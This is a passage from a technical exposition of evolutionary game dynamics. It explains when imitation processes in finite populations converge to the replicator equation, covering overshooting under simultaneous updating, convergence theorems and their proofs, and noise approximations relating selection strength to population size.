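where x* is the stable mix. Its slope at x* is 1 − s x*(1 − x*). In each round, a small distance from the stable mix is multiplied by this slope. For hawks and doves s = 1 and x* = 1/3, so the slope is 1 − 2/9 = 7/9, and the distance shrinks by two ninths per round. A negative slope would mean that the population overshoots, and a slope below −1 that the overshooting grows.

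Neither can happen under proportional imitation. Both b − d and c − a are gaps between an A-player's and a B-player's payoff, so neither is larger than Δ, and s is at most 2. Since x*(1 − x*) is at most 1/4, the slope is at least 1/2. The right-hand side also increases with x everywhere, so a hawk share that starts below one third stays below it. Starting from 10%, the share is 29.0% after ten rounds, compared with 28.6% after ten units of time under the differential equation. For two-strategy games in one population, simultaneous updating with this rule therefore changes the numbers slightly but doesn't change the outcome.

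*On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* asks what happens at larger values of s, up to the point where the equation would produce shares below 0 or above 1. The answers depend on x*:

- As long as s is at most 2/(x*(1 − x*)), the population reaches the stable mix from every mixed starting point.
- If x* is below one third or above two thirds, this covers every permitted s.
- If x* lies between one third and two thirds, the mix loses its stability once s exceeds 2/(x*(1 − x*)).
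- If x* lies between about 44% and 56%, a still larger s leads to chaos in the sense of Li and Yorke. There is then an uncountable set of starting states whose paths, taken in pairs, come arbitrarily close and separate again infinitely often.

For example, with x* = 45%, the share starts to alternate between two values at s ≈ 8.1 and to cycle through four at about 10.5, and a cycle of three appears at 12.5.

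These values are impossible if each player observes only one other player per round. The threshold 2/(x*(1 − x*)) is always at least 8, and one observation per round allows s to be at most 2. For example, if x* = 1/2, s = 8 and 25% of the population are A-players, the equation has half of all B-players switching in a single round, although only a quarter of them observe an A-player. To switch that fast, players would have to make several comparisons per round, all based on the same outdated payoffs.

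Bielawski and colleagues multiply the copying rates by two different constants, one for leaving A and one for leaving B. They prove that for every game of the hawk–dove type, some pair of constants leads to chaos if the time step is long enough. Here too, the rates go beyond the maximum probability of 1 that one comparison allows. At the largest constants they permit for a stable mix of one third, a dove copies one of the first few hawks it observes at a rate of 12. Their simulations also show that chaos in this sense need not be visible. With the mix at 25%, for a narrow range of time steps, one starting point leads to the mix and another to endless irregular swings.

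Overshooting matters in practice for rules that react more steeply to small payoff gaps. Under the Fermi rule with expected payoffs, the slope for hawks and doves is 1 − β/3, so the stable mix becomes unstable once β exceeds 6. Players who copy anybody with a higher expected payoff overshoot immediately. From 30%, the share of hawks goes to 51%, 26%, 45%, 20%, 37% and 14%, and never settles. If the same players revise one at a time, the share goes straight to one third.

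### Matching pennies

Small steps don't guarantee the right outcome if the differential equation has closed orbits. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. Players in the first population earn 1 if the coins match and 0 otherwise, and players in the second earn 1 if they differ. Let x and y be the shares of heads in the two populations. With Δ = 1, the differential equations are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

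dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x).

The product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant along every solution, so the populations cycle around the even mix forever, on an orbit set by the starting point.

Under simultaneous updating, this product falls in every round unless both populations are exactly at the even mix, so the populations spiral outwards. This happens because each step follows the tangent to the current orbit, and the tangent lies outside the orbit. Close to the even mix, the distance from it grows by about 12% per round. A full turn takes between 13 and 14 rounds, after which the distance is 4.5 times as large.

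If only a fraction θ of each population revises per round, the distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of √(1 + θ²/4) per round. With θ = 0.05, it grows by 0.6% per unit of time and about 8% per full cycle. The growth disappears only as θ goes to zero, so the orbits close only in that limit. Schlag's theorem applies to this game and implies that, if everybody revises at once, a large enough population will follow the outward spiral for any number of rounds fixed in advance.

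### Two populations of unequal size

In the inspection game, the orbits are also closed, and they depend on how often each side revises. A citizen who commits a crime gains 4 if nobody inspects and loses 6 if caught. An inspector loses 1 by inspecting and gains 4 for catching a criminal. Nobody gains by switching when 25% of citizens commit crimes and 40% of inspectors inspect. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* shows that M/N, the number of inspectors per citizen, doesn't affect this mix or the averages over a cycle. The ratio does change the shape of the orbits, and rescaling time can't undo that.

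The paper's constant of motion, which corresponds to x(1 − x)y(1 − y) in matching pennies, gives the size of the swings. The table shows the swings when half the citizens are criminals and half the inspectors are inspecting at the start.

| Citizens per inspector | Range of the criminal share | Range of the inspecting share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% to 55% | 23% to 59% |
| 10 | 8% to 50% | 5% to 85% |

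Inspectors who revise ten times as fast swing much further, while citizens swing slightly less. Small cycles also become about 3.2 times shorter, which is the square root of ten. When inspectors are extremely rare, almost all or almost none of them inspect at any moment. The range of the criminal share then no longer depends on the penalty or on the gain from crime. (In a finite population, orbits that pass this close to 0% or 100% also affect which strategy dies out.)

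The ratio M/N matters only because one citizen and one inspector revise in each step, whatever the sizes of the two groups. If every person revised at the same average rate, the ratio would drop out of the equations. A modeller who keeps the ratio is therefore assuming that each member of the smaller group revises more often, and should have a reason to believe this.

### When players of one strategy revise more often

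Revision speeds can also differ within a population. Hawks who have been injured, for example, might reconsider more often than doves. (How often people play is a separate matter.) If hawks revise at rate r_A and doves at rate r_B, the hawk share changes at the rate

x(1 − x)[r_B q(π_B, π_A) − r_A q(π_A, π_B)],

where q(u, v) is again the probability that a player who earned u copies one who earned v. With equal rates, whatever the two copying probabilities have in common cancels out. With unequal rates it no longer does, and the size of the effect depends on how much copying goes against the payoff advantage. *Mean Dynamics* lists inflows and outflows separately, which makes the calculation easy for other rules as well.

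The table gives the hawk share at rest for three cases in the example.

| Who revises twice as often | Proportional imitation, expected payoffs | Proportional imitation, realised payoffs | 2005 rule with w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| hawks | 33% | 17% | 0% |
| doves | 33% | 56% | 67% |

Under proportional imitation with expected payoffs, only one of the two strategies loses players in any given state. The revision rates therefore change how fast the mix moves on either side of one third, but not where it comes to rest. The constants that Bielawski and colleagues attach to the two strategies have the same effect. With realised payoffs, hawks copy doves and doves copy hawks at every mix, so the strategy whose players revise more often loses more of them.

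Weak selection makes this worse because it leaves most copying unrelated to payoffs. Under the 2005 rule with w = 0.1, hawks die out if they revise 10% more often than doves, even though a lone hawk among doves earns twice as much as a dove.

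## In what sense does the random process converge to the equation?

The derivations so far show only that the process's expected change from each state matches the equation. They don't show whether a population that starts with 10% hawks will still be near the equation's solution after ten units of time, which is 10N random steps.

A random process whose expected change matches the equation need not stay close to the equation's solution. Suppose hawks and doves always earn the same, so the equation is dx/dt = 0, and in each step the whole population copies one randomly drawn player with probability 1/N and otherwise stays the same. If 20% are hawks, a copying event moves their share to 1 with probability 0.2 and to 0 with probability 0.8, so the expected change is exactly zero. But after one unit of time (N steps), about 63% of such populations consist only of hawks or only of doves, however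 large N is.

Pairwise imitation avoids this because each step moves the share by at most 1/N, and many small random steps tend to cancel. Izquierdo and Izquierdo illustrate the effect in *Stochastic approximation to understand simple simulation models* with walkers who step north with probability 0.4 and in each other direction with probability 0.2. Walkers who start in the middle of an 8-by-8 garden leave it on all sides. In a 200-by-200 desert, a walker who starts in the middle needs about 500 steps to reach the northern edge. By then the walker has typically strayed only 14 steps sideways, while the eastern and western edges are 100 steps away, so nearly every walker leaves on the north side.

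Unlike with these walkers, a chance deviation among imitators affects the changes expected later. If a population happens to gain a few extra hawks, its payoffs change, so its expected change differs from the one on the equation's path. A proof has to show that such errors don't build up too fast.

### A bound on the largest deviation

Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, bound the probability that the process strays from the solution at any moment during a fixed period. For a single population, they assume the following:

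- One player at a time may switch, and steps are 1/N apart, so a strategy's share changes by 1/N or not at all.
- The probability of each switch is a continuous function of the population state. It doesn't depend on the date or on N.
- The expected change per unit of time, F(x), is Lipschitz. This means that some constant λ satisfies |F(x) − F(y)| ≤ λ|x − y| for all states x and y, so F has no jumps and is nowhere steeper than λ.

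Let D be the largest distance, in any strategy's share and at any time between 0 and T, between the process and the solution that starts from the same state. Then for every ε > 0 and all sufficiently large N,

Pr(D ≥ ε) ≤ 2m exp(−ε²cN).

Here m is the dimension of the state space, which is one less than the number of strategies, so m = 1 for hawks and doves. The constant c depends on T and F but not on N or the starting state. (The wording of the result suggests that one c serves for every T, but the c in the proof shrinks rapidly as T grows.)

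D is a maximum over the whole period, so the bound covers entire paths. Darling (2002), in *Fluid Limits of Pure Jump Markov Processes*, calls this kind of convergence uniform in probability. It requires that T be fixed before N grows. If N is fixed and time is unlimited, a population of imitators can still end up far from the solution.

### How the proof works

The proof starts by splitting each step into its expected change and a remainder. If X_k is the hawk share after k steps, then

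X_{k+1} = X_k + (1/N)[F(X_k) + U_k].

The noise U_k is the actual change in the number of hawks at step k minus the expected change, F. Under the proportional imitation rule with expected payoffs, F is 0.0213 when 20% of the population are hawks, so U_k is 0.9787 if a dove switches and −0.0213 if nobody does. The mean of U_k is zero, whatever happened in earlier steps.

There are NT steps between time 0 and time T. The running total of the noise terms U_k/N over these steps is a martingale, meaning that each new term has mean zero given the past. The terms are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add. Each variance is at most 1/N², so the total noise has variance at most T/N and typical size at most √(T/N).

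Benaïm and Weibull need more than the variance, since they want to control the noise throughout the period. They use an exponential inequality for martingales with bounded steps, according to which the noise exceeds a level η at some time before T with probability at most

2m exp(−η²N/(2ΓT)), where Γ = (√2 + ‖F‖)²

and ‖F‖ is the greatest speed at which the solution can move through the state space. For hawks and doves, Γ is about 2.3.

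The last step deals with the build-up of errors. Let d(t) be the distance between process and solution at time t. It consists of the accumulated noise and of the error that arises because F takes a slightly different value at the process's position than at the solution's. By the Lipschitz condition, that difference is at most λ times the distance, so if the noise never exceeds η,

d(t) ≤ η + λ ∫₀ᵗ d(s) ds.

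(This leaves out a small term, at most 2λT/N, which arises because the process moves in steps.) Grönwall's inequality states that any d satisfying this condition also satisfies d(t) ≤ η exp(λt). It works like compound interest, with an initial error η growing at rate λ. To deviate by ε, the process therefore needs noise of at least (ε/2)exp(−λT), provided that N is large enough for the stepping term to account for no more than the other half of ε. Putting this value of η into the martingale inequality gives the theorem, with

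c = exp(−2λT)/(8ΓT).

The same argument using only the variance would give a bound that falls as 1/N. The exponential bound allows a stronger conclusion because its sum over all population sizes is finite, while the sum of 1/N is infinite. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the finite sum implies that with probability one only finitely many population sizes produce a deviation of ε or more.

### What the bound is worth for hawks and doves

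The running example has F(x) = (1/3)x(1 − x)(1 − 3x). Its slope is steepest at x = 1, where it equals 2/3, so λ = 2/3. Over T = 10 units of time, the growth factor exp(λT) is about 790. For a population of 10,000, the typical size of the noise is at most √(10/10,000), or about 0.03. Multiplying that by 790 gives an error bound of about 25, which is useless for a share that lies between 0 and 1.

The full formula gives no better bound. With ε = 0.05 and T = 10, the bound stays above 1 until the population reaches about 32 billion, and it falls to 5% only at about 170 billion. Doubling T to 20 makes these population sizes more than a million times larger. Yet when 10,000 players compare the results of single games, the number of hawks typically differs from its resting point by only about 50, or half a percentage point of the population.

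The bound is loose mainly because Grönwall's inequality uses the steepest possible growth rate for errors throughout. The slope of 2/3 occurs only where nearly everybody is a hawk, and a population moving from 10% to one third hawks never gets near that state. On that path the growth of errors can be calculated exactly. A population slightly ahead of the solution is just at a later point of the same path, so the distance between them changes in proportion to the speed at which the share of hawks rises. This speed is 0.0210 at the start, peaks at 0.0234 and falls to 0.0096 after ten units of time. An early error therefore grows by 11% at most and then shrinks to less than half its original size. The theorem shows that the deviation disappears as N grows, but finding out how many players are enough requires calculating or simulating the noise itself.

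Because the bound concerns shares, it guarantees little about the number of players using a rare strategy. If one hawk starts among 9,999 doves, with expected payoffs and the proportional imitation rule, the equation gives 28 hawks after ten units of time. The average over many runs is also 28, but one run in six has five hawks or fewer, and one in eight has more than 56. Nearly all these outcomes are within one percentage point of the solution when measured as shares, as the theorem requires, but the equation's number of hawks is often wrong by a factor of two or more.

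### Does the theorem cover pairwise imitation?

In one of Benaïm and Weibull's examples, a player compares payoffs with a random other player and imitates them if their payoff is higher by more than a random threshold, which may represent a switching cost, an error of observation or a personal preference. If the threshold is uniformly distributed over a range that covers all possible payoff differences, they obtain the replicator equation. With a threshold between −Δ and Δ, the probability of switching is 1/2 + (payoff gap)/(2Δ), which is the rule Traulsen and colleagues proposed in 2005 with w = 1. A threshold between 0 and Δ gives the proportional imitation rule.

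Strictly speaking, the processes derived earlier violate one of the hypotheses. Players don't observe or play against themselves, so the switching probabilities contain terms such as N − 1 and depend on N. This is easy to repair. For hawks and doves who compare expected payoffs, the exact expected change per unit of time differs from F(x) by at most about 0.22/N. Over a period T, this adds at most about 0.22T/N to the noise term that Grönwall's inequality multiplies, which vanishes faster than the noise as N grows.

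Izquierdo and Izquierdo use a theorem that allows for this, which the psychologist M. Frank Norman proved around 1970 for models of learning in small steps. The expected change only has to approach a smooth function F with an error of order 1/N, while the variance of the scaled steps must converge and their third moments must stay bounded. The conclusion is weaker than Benaïm and Weibull's. The process is close to the equation's solution at each fixed time with a probability that tends to one, but the theorem doesn't give an exponential rate.

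They apply it to hawks and doves with payoffs of 0, 3, 1 and 2, who copy another player if that player's last game went better. The exact expected change is

N²/(N − 1)² × x(1 − x)(1 − 2x + 1/N),

and its limit is x(1 − x)(1 − 2x), the same equation that the running example gives under this rule. They simulated populations of several sizes for ten units of time, starting from 20% hawks. Small populations soon consisted entirely of hawks, while large ones followed the solution towards one half. They also prove convergence for this copying rule in games with any payoffs and any number of players.

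If players compare expected payoffs and copy anybody who does better, neither theorem applies, because the expected change jumps from 0.22 to −0.22 as the share of hawks passes one third. Benaïm and Weibull exclude best-reply behaviour for the same reason. Rules with such jumps need other methods. *From Discrete to Continuous Highest-earning Imitation Dynamics* (2026) studies players who copy the highest earner and proves, under its conditions, that the fluctuations in the share of A-players vanish with probability one as N grows.

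### Earlier proofs and the limit for a single player

The general result is older than its use in game theory. Kurtz (1970), in *Solutions of ordinary differential equations as limits of pure jump Markov processes*, proved a law of large numbers for random processes of this type, with examples such as radioactive decay and population growth in mind. In Kurtz's setting, the jumps happen at random times, as they do if each player revises at their own random times. Benaïm and Weibull verify that their own results also hold in this case.

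Benaïm and Weibull credit several earlier versions of the finite-time result for games, including 1995 work by Richard Boylan and by Ken Binmore, Larry Samuelson and Richard Vaughan. Binmore and colleagues proved it for one process in two-strategy coordination games. Benaïm and Weibull describe the exponential rate as their own contribution. In Schlag's 1994 limit theorem, the time span is also fixed first and N chosen afterwards, but all players revise at once and the limit is a difference equation.

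All these results describe the population as a whole, but Tanabe (2004), in *A Result for Approximation of Imitational Behavior in Large Populations*, also describes individual players. As N grows, the random process of each player's behaviour converges to the same McKean process. The switching probabilities of a McKean process depend on its own distribution, which here is the share of each strategy in the population. These shares follow the deterministic equation that Björnerstedt and Weibull had assumed for a continuum of imitators.

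A single player's strategy therefore changes at random even in an infinite population. For example, when players compare the results of single games, a population with one third hawks is at rest under the replicator equation, but each hawk turns into a dove after five units of time on average, and each dove turns into a hawk after ten. The two flows are equal because there are twice as many doves as hawks.

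### The gap in Fontanari's proof

Fontanari's proof also follows a single player, and its non-rigorous step is the move from that player to the population. He equates P_α, the probability that the player is a hawk who earned α, with I_α/N, the fraction of such hawks in the population, by appealing to the law of large numbers. In its usual form, that law applies to independent draws, and players who have been copying one another are not independent.

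The symmetry between players, which Fontanari also uses, implies that P_α is the average of I_α/N over many runs, but not that the two are close in any one run. Take the population that occasionally copies a single player, and suppose that 20% of the players, chosen at random, are hawks at the start. The players are then symmetric, and each is a hawk with probability 0.2 at every later time, but the actual fraction of hawks sooner or later becomes 0 or 1.

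A complete proof must show why the fraction stays close to its average. The martingale argument does this by showing that the variance of the total noise is at most T/N. Another approach is to prove that players become independent of each other as N grows. This property is called propagation of chaos, and it is the subject of *The propagation of chaos for interacting individuals in a large population* (2006).

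Fontanari's conclusion is nevertheless correct. If all players play a new game before each comparison, the number of hawks alone determines the switching probabilities. The expected change is then a polynomial in x plus an error of order 1/N, so Norman's theorem applies. If players keep old results, the state of the process must also include those results. The theorems can still hold for this larger state, but the limit is a system of equations that tracks hawks and doves by remembered payoff, which generally doesn't reduce to the replicator equation.

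### How fast simulated populations converge

In 2005, Traulsen and colleagues measured how fast the process converges to the equation as N grows. They used the same prisoner's dilemma as in their comparison of the standard and adjusted replicator equations, again with w = 0.9, and started with 10% defectors. Under their rule the replicator equation becomes dx/dt = 0.3x(1 − x), where x is the share of defectors, and x reaches 50% after 7.3 units of time. They recorded the share of defectors in each simulation at that time and averaged it over a million runs. The gap between this average and 50% shrank in proportion to 1/N, and so did the variance between runs. The Moran process converged to the adjusted replicator equation at the same rate.

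These results describe statistics over many runs. A single population typically deviates by the square root of the variance, so its deviation falls only as 1/√N. For the 2005 rule, the leading terms of an expansion in 1/N give a variance of about 2.8/N and an average share about 1.9/N below one half. With 200 players, the average over all runs is about 49%, but a typical run is some 12 percentage points away from 50%.

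The average lags behind the equation because the growth rate is a curved function of the share. Some runs are above 50% and others below, and in both groups x(1 − x) is smaller than it is at 50%. Each defector gains slightly because it doesn't play against itself, which makes up for about a third of the lag.

A million runs are necessary to see such a small effect. With 10,000 players, the lag is about 0.0002, and the average over a thousand runs would have a random error of about 0.0005. The measurement checks the two leading terms of the expansion at one moment in one game. It doesn't test the largest deviation along a path, which Benaïm and Weibull's theorem bounds.

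### Recent proofs for the Moran process

The 2005 derivation replaces the probabilities of the separate states i/N with a density and expands that density in powers of 1/N, assuming without proof that it is smooth. Morandotti and Orlando (2025), in *Replicator dynamics as the large population limit of a discrete Moran process*, obtain the limit without this assumption, for a Moran process with any finite number of strategies.

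Imagine running the same population many times and marking the state of each run as a point. At any moment the points form a cloud, which a probability distribution Λ_t describes. Morandotti and Orlando show that, up to an error that vanishes in the limit, this distribution satisfies the continuity equation

∂Λ/∂t + div(bΛ) = 0,

where b is the right-hand side of the replicator equation. The same equation describes dye carried along by a current. Each point of the cloud moves along a solution of the replicator equation, and the cloud doesn't spread through noise.

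They then show that the distributions converge. They use the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into another. Simple estimates don't rule out that the distributions change faster and faster as N grows, so they use a finer estimate to prove that every sequence of distributions has a convergent subsequence. Every such limit solves the continuity equation, which has only one solution for a given starting distribution, so the whole sequence converges. If all runs start from the same state, the average distance between the population and the replicator solution goes to zero at each time. Unlike Benaïm and Weibull's theorem, this result does not give a rate of convergence.

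This result covers selection that weakens as the population grows. If τ is the length of a step, the population size N grows as τ^(−α) and the selection strength w shrinks as τ^β, with α + β = 1 and α > 1/2. This means that one unit of time contains about N/w steps and that wN goes to infinity. For instance, w could be 1/√N. With 10,000 players, w is then 0.01 and a unit of time has a million steps, or 100 per player. Slower selection leaves time for more random replacements, but because wN goes to infinity, their effects still average out.

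At α = 1/2 they no longer do. *Scaling Limits for Moran Processes on Metric Strategy Spaces* (Almi, Durastanti and colleagues, 2026) also covers this case. If w shrinks in proportion to 1/N, the limit is the replicator equation with a lasting noise term, and if w shrinks faster, only noise remains. With two strategies, the limit is the Kimura equation, the standard model of random drift in population genetics. If w stays fixed and payoffs are not negative, the limit is a deterministic equation of replicator type with a modified right-hand side, as one would expect from the adjusted replicator equation. *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* (2025) also ties the parameters of the Moran process to N so that selection and drift both remain, and concludes that the process's link to the replicator equation is "not as strong as one might expect".

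Almi and colleagues also allow infinitely many strategies, such as every pitch at which a bird could sing. The population state is then a probability distribution over strategies, and Λ_t is a probability distribution over population states.

Neither of these two proofs is about pairwise imitation, but the older theorems already cover it when the copying rule is fixed and there are finitely many strategies. If w shrinks as N grows, the switching probabilities depend on N, so Benaïm and Weibull's theorem no longer applies directly, but their argument still works. Under the 2005 rule, a time span T contains NT/w steps, each of which adds at most 1/(4N²) to the variance of the noise. The total is at most T/(4wN), which vanishes if wN goes to infinity, the same condition as for the Moran process. Under the proportional imitation rule, multiplying the copying probability by w also reduces the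 number of switches. The variance is then at most T/(4N), so the noise vanishes as N grows, however weak selection is.

Benaïm and Weibull's bound does not cover infinitely many strategies, because its factor m becomes infinite. The approach of Almi and colleagues would be useful here for imitation too. The 2005 rule looks like the easiest case, since its expected change has the same form as that of the Moran process under weak selection, apart from the factor 1/Δ, but it would still need a proof.

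## How large must the population be, and how strong must selection be?

Benaïm and Weibull's theorem guarantees that noise vanishes as N grows, but its bound is too loose to show whether 100 or 10,000 players are enough. Keeping the largest term that the replicator equation omits gives a better estimate.

### The equation with noise

Let P(i) be the probability that the population has i hawks. In one step, P(i) gains from populations with i − 1 hawks that move up and from populations with i + 1 hawks that move down, and it loses from populations that leave i:

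change in P(i) = T⁺(i−1)P(i−1) + T⁻(i+1)P(i+1) − [T⁺(i) + T⁻(i)]P(i).

Physicists call this the master equation. It is exact, but it consists of N + 1 linked equations. In a large population neighbouring states have nearly equal probabilities, so Traulsen and colleagues replace them with a smooth density ρ(x, t) = N P(i), where x = i/N and one step lasts 1/N. The right-hand side then contains the differences

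T⁺ρ at x − 1/N minus T⁺ρ at x, and T⁻ρ at x + 1/N minus T⁻ρ at x.

A Taylor expansion of the first difference gives −(1/N) times the slope of T⁺ρ plus 1/(2N²) times its second derivative. The second difference gives the same for T⁻ρ, except that the slope has a plus sign. The left-hand side is about (1/N) ∂ρ/∂t. Multiplying everything by N yields the Fokker–Planck equation:

∂ρ/∂t = −∂/∂x [(T⁺ − T⁻)ρ] + ½ ∂²/∂x² [((T⁺ + T⁻)/N) ρ].

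The first term shifts the distribution at speed T⁺ − T⁻, the expected change per unit time. The second term widens the distribution, and without it every population would follow the deterministic limit. Each switch moves the share up or down by 1/N, so one step adds about (T⁺ + T⁻)/N² to the variance, and the N steps in a unit of time add about (T⁺ + T⁻)/N. The exact variance has (T⁺ − T⁻)² subtracted from the sum T⁺ + T⁻, which changes the result by 0.3% at 20% hawks under the 2005 rule with w = 1. Traulsen and Hauert warn that physicists call the first term drift, while biologists use "drift" for the random movement in the second.

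A matching equation describes a single population rather than a distribution:

dx/dt = T⁺ − T⁻ + √((T⁺ + T⁻)/N) ξ(t),

where ξ is white noise, which has no memory. This is a stochastic differential equation, also called a Langevin equation. To simulate it over a short time h, add (T⁺ − T⁻)h to the share, and then add √((T⁺ + T⁻)h/N) times a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution. The probabilities T⁺ and T⁻ must come from the state at the start of the interval, because players respond to the population they find. The noise is zero at x = 0 and x = 1, so a lost strategy stays lost.

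At 20% hawks under the 2005 rule with w = 1, selection raises the hawk share by 0.021 in one unit of time. Random changes over the same time have a standard deviation of 0.04 with 100 players, about twice the effect of selection, and 0.004 with 10,000 players, about a fifth of it. Over longer times, random changes become smaller relative to the effect of selection, because they partly cancel while selection's changes add up.

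Traulsen and Hauert used the Fermi rule to simulate a game in which A earns more than B against either opponent, starting from 20% A-players. Their 100,000 runs spread out quickly with 100 players and stayed close together with 10,000. For their payoffs, the noise term implies that the share of A-players has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points after one unit of time with 100 players, and 0.5 with 10,000.

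Solving the stochastic equation takes as long for a million players as for a thousand, whereas a direct simulation needs N updates per unit of time. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2012), in *Stochastic differential equations for evolutionary dynamics with demographic noise and mutations*, compared the two methods in a rock-paper-scissors game and found excellent agreement, even in small populations. The approximation got worse when they added random switching at a rate far below 1/N. A finite population then spends long periods without one of the strategies, whereas in the stochastic equation a strategy's share can come arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it.

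### Why the product wN matters

For hawks and doves under the 2005 rule,

T⁺ − T⁻ = (w/3) x(1 − x)(1 − 3x) and (T⁺ + T⁻)/N = x(1 − x)/N.

The selection strength w affects only the first expression, and apart from the small self-play correction, N affects only the second. Selection shrinks a small deviation from one third hawks by a factor of 2.7 every 4.5/w units of time. Without selection (w = 0), noise shrinks the average of x(1 − x), which is half the chance that two random players use different strategies, by the same factor about every N units. Selection therefore dominates when wN is much larger than 1.

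If time is measured in units of 1/w, population size and selection strength enter the Fokker–Planck equation only through their product. A population of 10,000 with w = 0.01 behaves like a population of 100 with w = 1, but a hundred times more slowly. A modeller can therefore study a million players with w = 0.001 by simulating a thousand with w = 1. The self-play correction differs between the two populations, but with a thousand players it moves the stable mix by only 0.1 percentage points.

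The size of the fluctuations follows from a balance. Let y = x − 1/3 be a small deviation from the stable mix. Selection pulls it back at the rate (2w/9)y, while noise adds 2/(9N) to its variance per unit of time. The average of y² therefore changes at the rate

−(4w/9) × (average of y²) + 2/(9N),

which is zero when the average of y² is 1/(2wN). The standard deviation is 1/√(2wN). The table gives it in percentage points.

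| Selection strength w | 100 players | 10,000 players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 22 (unreliable) | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 71 (impossible) | 7.1 |

The calculation assumes that the population stays near one third hawks. A standard deviation of 71 percentage points can't be right, because a share between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 50 points. With a standard deviation of 22 points, the all-dove state is only one and a half standard deviations away, so the population soon loses one of its strategies.

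A formula from the 2006 paper by Traulsen and colleagues shows how badly the approximation fails there. Suppose that players very rarely switch at random, so that no strategy disappears for good. For mixed populations, the long-run density is then proportional to

exp(−wN(x − 1/3)²) / (x(1 − x)).

The exponential is the bell curve with variance 1/(2wN), but the denominator adds weight near 0 and 1. In a population of 100 with w = 0.1, the denominator has the larger effect, and one hawk is about seven times as likely as 33 hawks. With w = 1, 33 hawks are more than a thousand times as likely as one.

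To keep the standard deviation at one percentage point, the population needs 5,000/w players: 5,000 at w = 1, but half a million at w = 0.01. For other games with a stable mix, the standard deviation is

√(Δ/(2wN|a − b − c + d|)).

The standard deviation is the same wherever the stable mix lies, so fluctuations matter more when the mix is close to a pure state. If two hawks who meet earn −200 each, the stable mix has 0.5% hawks. With 10,000 players and w = 1, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.71 percentage points, which is larger than the hawk share. A population that is large enough when the stable mix has one third hawks can therefore be far too small when one strategy is rare.

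*Imitation, internal absorption and the reversal of local drift* (Galla, 2018) shows that, in a hawk–dove game with a stable mix of one half, a population tends to approach the mix if it starts further than about 1/√(2N) from it, and to move away if it starts closer. Noise therefore keeps the population at this typical distance from the mix, whereas under the replicator equation it would settle there.

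### Thresholds and cycles

In a game where each strategy is the best reply to itself, noise can decide which strategy wins. In Loginov's example of such a game, A takes over under the replicator equation if it starts above 30%. Under the 2005 rule with w = 1, a population of 10,000 that starts with 31% A-players ends up all playing B in about one run in twenty. With 100 players, this happens in nearly one run in four, even when A starts at 35%.

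The starting point therefore matters as much as the population size in simulation tests of the equation. *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* (2024) compares imitation among 10,000 players with the replicator equation and finds very small finite-size effects for populations that start far from the separatrix, the border between starting points that lead to different outcomes.

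Cycles are even more fragile, because nothing pulls a disturbed population back to its old orbit. In matching pennies, the replicator equation keeps the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) constant. Under the 2005 rule with two populations of N players, noise reduces the product at an average rate of 2/N, so it halves in about 0.35N units of time. A small cycle takes about 12.6/w units. With 100 players in each population, the product halves in about three cycles if w = 1. If w = 0.1, it halves in less than a third of a cycle, too soon for the predicted orbit to become visible.

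The outcome also depends on the update rule. Traulsen and colleagues found in 2005 that under their own rule the populations move away from the even mix at every finite size. Under the Moran process, they move away from it only below a critical population size and approach it above that size. The critical size falls as selection gets stronger.

### What if selection weakens as the population grows?

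Chalub and Souza (2008), in *From discrete to continuous evolution models*, worked out the possible limits of the Moran process when selection and population size change together. Their later paper, *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics*, writes the selection strength as N^(−α). (This α measures how fast selection weakens. In Morandotti and Orlando's theorem, the same letter described the growth of the population.)

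The regimes follow from counting steps. Over M steps, selection moves the share by about wM/N, and noise adds a variance of about M/N². With w = N^(−α), selection therefore takes about N/w = N^(1+α) steps to change the share by a finite amount. Over that time, the variance is about 1/(wN) = N^(α−1).

| Selection shrinks as N^(−α) | Steps per unit of time | Limit as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 < α < 1 | N^(1+α) | replicator equation |
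| α = 1 | N² | replicator equation with lasting noise |
| α > 1 | N² | noise only |

When α is above 1, noise takes about N² steps to have an effect, and over that time selection moves the share by only N^(1−α), which goes to zero as N grows. If a unit of time had fewer steps than the table gives, the share would not change in the limit, and with many more steps there would be no meaningful limit. Morandotti and Orlando proved their theorem for the first row of the table, where wN goes to infinity.

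The exponent describes how w scales with N across a sequence of populations, so it can't be determined from a single population. For example, 10,000 players with w = 0.01 fit both w = N^(−1/2), in the first row, and w = 100/N, in the second. We can measure wN, which is 100 here. Even when the replicator equation is the correct limit, the population may have to be very large before the equation is a good approximation. With w = N^(−0.9), a million players give wN ≈ 4, and noise still dominates.

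The same regimes apply to the 2005 rule. Under weak selection, the Moran process has T⁺ − T⁻ ≈ w x(1 − x)(π_A − π_B) and T⁺ + T⁻ ≈ 2x(1 − x). The 2005 rule divides the first by Δ and halves the second, so it gives the same balance of selection and noise if its w is Δ/2 times the Moran process's w, which is 1.5 times for hawks and doves. This constant factor doesn't affect the exponent. The same holds for the Fermi rule, with β in place of 2w/Δ.

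These results don't apply to the proportional imitation rule if w multiplies its copying probability, because lowering w then slows selection and noise equally. The limit is the replicator equation for every α, and only N determines how closely the population follows it.

Even when the replicator equation describes most runs well, it may not match their average. *The frequency-dependent Wright-Fisher model* (2011) reports that in large but finite populations, at intermediate times, the equation tracks the most likely state rather than the expected value. For example, most runs stay near one third hawks, but a few have already lost all their hawks and lower the average.

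### Does weak selection help or harm?

Weak selection makes smooth copying rules nearly linear, as the replicator equation requires, but it also increases the effect of noise relative to selection. For the rule to be nearly linear, β times the payoff gap between two players must be small, regardless of N. For noise to stay small, βN must be large. A smooth rule such as the Fermi rule therefore needs a small β and a population much larger than 1/β.

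The table shows both errors for hawks and doves who use the Fermi rule and compare the results of single games. All figures are in percentage points.

| β | Shift of the stable mix | Standard deviation, 100 players | Standard deviation, 10,000 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 18 (unreliable) | 1.8 |
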